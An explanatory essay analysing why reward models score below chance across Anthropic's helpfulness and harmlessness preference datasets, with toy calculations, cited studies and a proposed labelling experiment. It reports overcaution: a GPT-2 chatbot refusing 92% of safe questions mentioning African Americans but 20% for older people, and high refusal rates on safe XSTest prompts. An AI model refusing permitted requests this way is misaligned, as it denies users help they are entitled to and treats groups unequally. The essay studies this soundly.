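A perfect judge of helpfulness gets none of the clear pairs right and half of the close ones, so its accuracy is 25%. The labels are right 75% of the time on average. Helpfulness and harmlessness agree on half of the pairs, but putting 25% and 75% into the formula gives ρ = −1, which would mean that they never agree.

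Unless the labeling mistakes are assumed to be random, SteamSHP-XL's accuracy on corrected labels can only be given as a range. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the range is 24.2% to 44.2%. If 25.3% are wrong, it is 8.9% to 59.5%, which includes chance level. Allowing for the model's own mistakes about helpfulness would widen both ranges.

Some pairs may not have a single right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people's preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. People can also be inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the median person gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the rate was about a third. Small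 differences between the prompts may justify some of these gaps, but the term "label error" is still a simplification.

### A toy case in which one rule fits both datasets

Suppose one response refuses and the other answers in 70% of harmlessness pairs, and labellers prefer the refusal 90% of the time. In the other 30% of pairs, the responses differ only in quality, and any model picks the preferred one 70% of the time.

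A model that always prefers answers to refusals scores

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 28%

A model that recognises harmful prompts, and prefers refusals only there, scores

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84%

The two models behave identically on ordinary prompts, so they have the same accuracy on helpfulness pairs. One scoring rule therefore fits both datasets, even though a model trained only on helpfulness could easily learn the rule that scores 28%. Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar mechanism, in which mixed models first identify the kind of prompt.

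The 70% share of refusals is too high for Anthropic's data. Only 56.3% of the preferred responses that Chehbouni and colleagues audited were refusals, even counting failures to answer as refusals.

If the share in the toy case is 60%, refusals win in 54% of all pairs, close to the 56.3%. The model that always prefers answers then scores 34%, almost exactly SteamSHP-XL's result, and the model that recognises harmful prompts scores 82%. This doesn't prove that SteamSHP-XL used this rule, because other combinations of numbers would also give 34%. Meta's Safety model scores only 74.7%, compared with the 82% in the toy case, so the toy labels are probably less noisy than the real ones.

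### Three claims about an accuracy below chance

An accuracy below chance can seem to support any of three claims:

- The helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree on these pairs.
- A helpful-only model extrapolates wrongly to red-team prompts.
- No single model can fit both kinds of labels.

The toy case shows that a single model can fit both datasets even when the labels disagree and the helpful-only model extrapolates wrongly, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

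Finding out whether the labels disagree requires both helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs. Cross-dataset accuracy is only indirect evidence, because it uses a reward model's choices in place of the missing helpfulness labels. The annotators for the Beaver models labelled each pair for both qualities. Siththaranjan and colleagues' data could also provide a rough estimate of the disagreement, since the relabelled pairs have a worker's label for one quality and GPT-3.5's label for the other.

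An accuracy below chance is much better evidence that a reward model extrapolated wrongly, in the sense of going against what the harmlessness labellers wanted, than that helpfulness and harmlessness are opposed. A model can score below chance even when the goals aren't opposed. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models scored only 21% to 23% on three adversarial tests of helpfulness itself, where they apparently preferred polished answers to relevant ones.

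Only models trained on both kinds of labels can show whether a single model could fit both. Llama 2's Helpfulness model, which had trained on some safety data, scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 71.0% on its harmlessness pairs. *RewardBench* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.3% on helpfulness and 72.3% on harmlessness. These accuracies are close to the best results on either set, so any conflict between the labels lowers such models' accuracy little on these tests.

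The best evidence that no single model can fit both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons comes from Tanwar and Atanasova's small mixed models, which lost accuracy and had shared neurons with opposing effects. Even these models kept the broad behaviours from both kinds of training. Of the items that either single-kind model had got right, they got 95.8% of the hard AlpacaEval pairs and 87.2% of the offensive requests, but as few as 24% on the adversarial tests. This supports the claim that the two kinds of training compete within small models better than the claim that no model can fit both.

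### Requests where the useful answer is the harmful one

Chehbouni and colleagues doubt much of what other researchers write about a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they accept that some requests involve a real contradiction. For example, if a user asks for step-by-step instructions for killing someone, a purely helpful model would provide them and a harmless one would refuse. Annotators comparing these two responses would prefer the instructions for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness, so no single score could match both labels. Cleaner labels or a larger model would not remove this conflict.

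A developer needs a score that follows the harmlessness label when a request is dangerous and the helpfulness label when it isn't, rather than both labels at once. Such a score can rank responses consistently, and it mostly fits Anthropic's two datasets, because workers labelled red-team conversations for harm and ordinary conversations for helpfulness. The conflict also depends on which two responses the labeller sees, since a "hostage negotiator" reply could be both more helpful and less harmful than a bare refusal.

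This reply is less convincing for requests with both innocent and harmful uses. Suppose someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. The same instructions would help an owner who lost the key and a thief, and the prompt may not show which of them is asking. If it doesn't, a reward model can't separate the two cases, so any score it gives means either less help for owners or some help for thieves.

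Other apparent conflicts don't come from what the values require. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three chatbots directly on Anthropic's comparisons and asked them safe questions about discrimination, changing only the group named. The version of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of these questions when they mentioned African Americans but only 20% when they mentioned older people. Harmlessness can't explain this difference, because the questions were all safe. The chatbot had probably learned to associate certain groups with red-team prompts.

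Chehbouni and colleagues then removed every training conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. The GPT-2 chatbot's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for safe prompts and from 61.2% to 49.2% for unsafe prompts. Because both rates fell, the results do not show that the chatbot became better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

In a survey of 100 papers that cite Anthropic's 2022 work, about half attributed a trade-off to safety itself rather than to poor data or oversimplified goals. The refusals involving African Americans are a good reason not to assume that safety causes every loss of helpfulness.

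### Why 50% is ambiguous

A cross-dataset accuracy of 50% means that the model's choices are uncorrelated with the labels. This can happen because the model has learned nothing useful about these prompts, because helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated, or because the labels are almost random. It can also happen because strong agreement on some pairs cancels strong opposition on others.

The toy case shows this cancellation. If a third of the pairs contain a refusal, the model that always prefers answers ranks 10% of those pairs and 70% of the rest correctly, which averages exactly 50%. That is the same accuracy as guessing, even though the model chooses the answer over the preferred refusal in 90% of the pairs that contain one.

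*RewardBench* lists models that score 71% to 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 51% to 53% on its harmlessness pairs. Any of these explanations could apply to these models. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs with one refusal, two refusals and two answers would help distinguish cancellation from guessing.

Reward models with similar accuracy can also have different effects when used for training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues treated one reward model as the true standard and trained ten others on its preferences, reversing a different share of the pairs for each. They used these models to optimise chatbots, then measured how far each fell short of a chatbot optimised for the true standard. Higher accuracy generally helped, but the correlation was weak, and models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

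### Red-team prompts and ordinary use

Helpfulness and harmlessness should conflict far more often in Anthropic's harmlessness pairs than in ordinary chatbot use, because workers wrote the prompts to provoke harm. So even if the estimate of 18% agreement is right, and the two criteria favour different responses in the other 82% of these pairs, it doesn't show how often they conflict in ordinary use.

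If 1% of ordinary requests resembled the red-team prompts, they would add conflict in about 0.8% of all requests. If 5% did, the figure would be about 4%. Cross-dataset accuracy doesn't measure how common such requests are, and neither does the makeup of Anthropic's dataset. Harmlessness comparisons are about 27% of that dataset, but this share reflects how the company collected its data.

Even among red-team prompts, how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends on what the workers wrote. Chehbouni and colleagues found requests about violent crimes, but also questions about whether time flows only forward and what someone would write in alphabet soup. A good answer to the soup question is both helpful and harmless.

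### Labelling the same pairs for both questions

A more decisive experiment would start with ordinary prompts, red-team prompts and a sample of real requests, each with two responses from a current chatbot. One group of people would judge which response is more helpful, and another which is less harmful, so that neither judgment influences the other. Both groups could also mark a pair as a tie or say that both responses are bad. The share of pairs on which the two sets of labels disagree would measure conflict directly, without a reward model.

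At least two people should answer each question about each pair, so that the researchers can estimate the noise in the labels. Suppose two people answering the same question agree 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6, while the helpfulness and harmlessness labels agree only 35% of the time, a correlation of −0.3. If mistakes are independent and the labels for both questions are equally accurate, the true correlation is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5, so without mistakes the two labels would agree on about 25% of the pairs. The researchers could repeat the calculation separately for clear and close pairs, so that assuming one error rate for all pairs wouldn't distort the result.

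They would then train one reward model on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels for the same pairs, and test both models against both sets of labels on new pairs.

To measure wrong extrapolation, the researchers would train another helpful-only model on the same number of pairs, all from ordinary prompts. Suppose the two sets of labels agree on 30% of the red-team pairs. A helpful-only model that predicts the helpfulness labels perfectly would then score 30% on the harmlessness labels because the labels disagree, not because the model failed to generalise. If the model trained on all prompts scored close to 30% and the one trained only on ordinary prompts scored 10%, the lack of red-team prompts in training would account for the 20-point difference.

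Training a mixed model on harmlessness labels for dangerous requests and helpfulness labels for the rest would test whether one score can rank responses correctly on both. For a fair comparison, the mixed model should train on as many labels of each kind as the corresponding single-kind model, for the same number of passes. If it remained less accurate than the single-kind models as model size and data increased, especially on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting conflict than any accuracy below chance.
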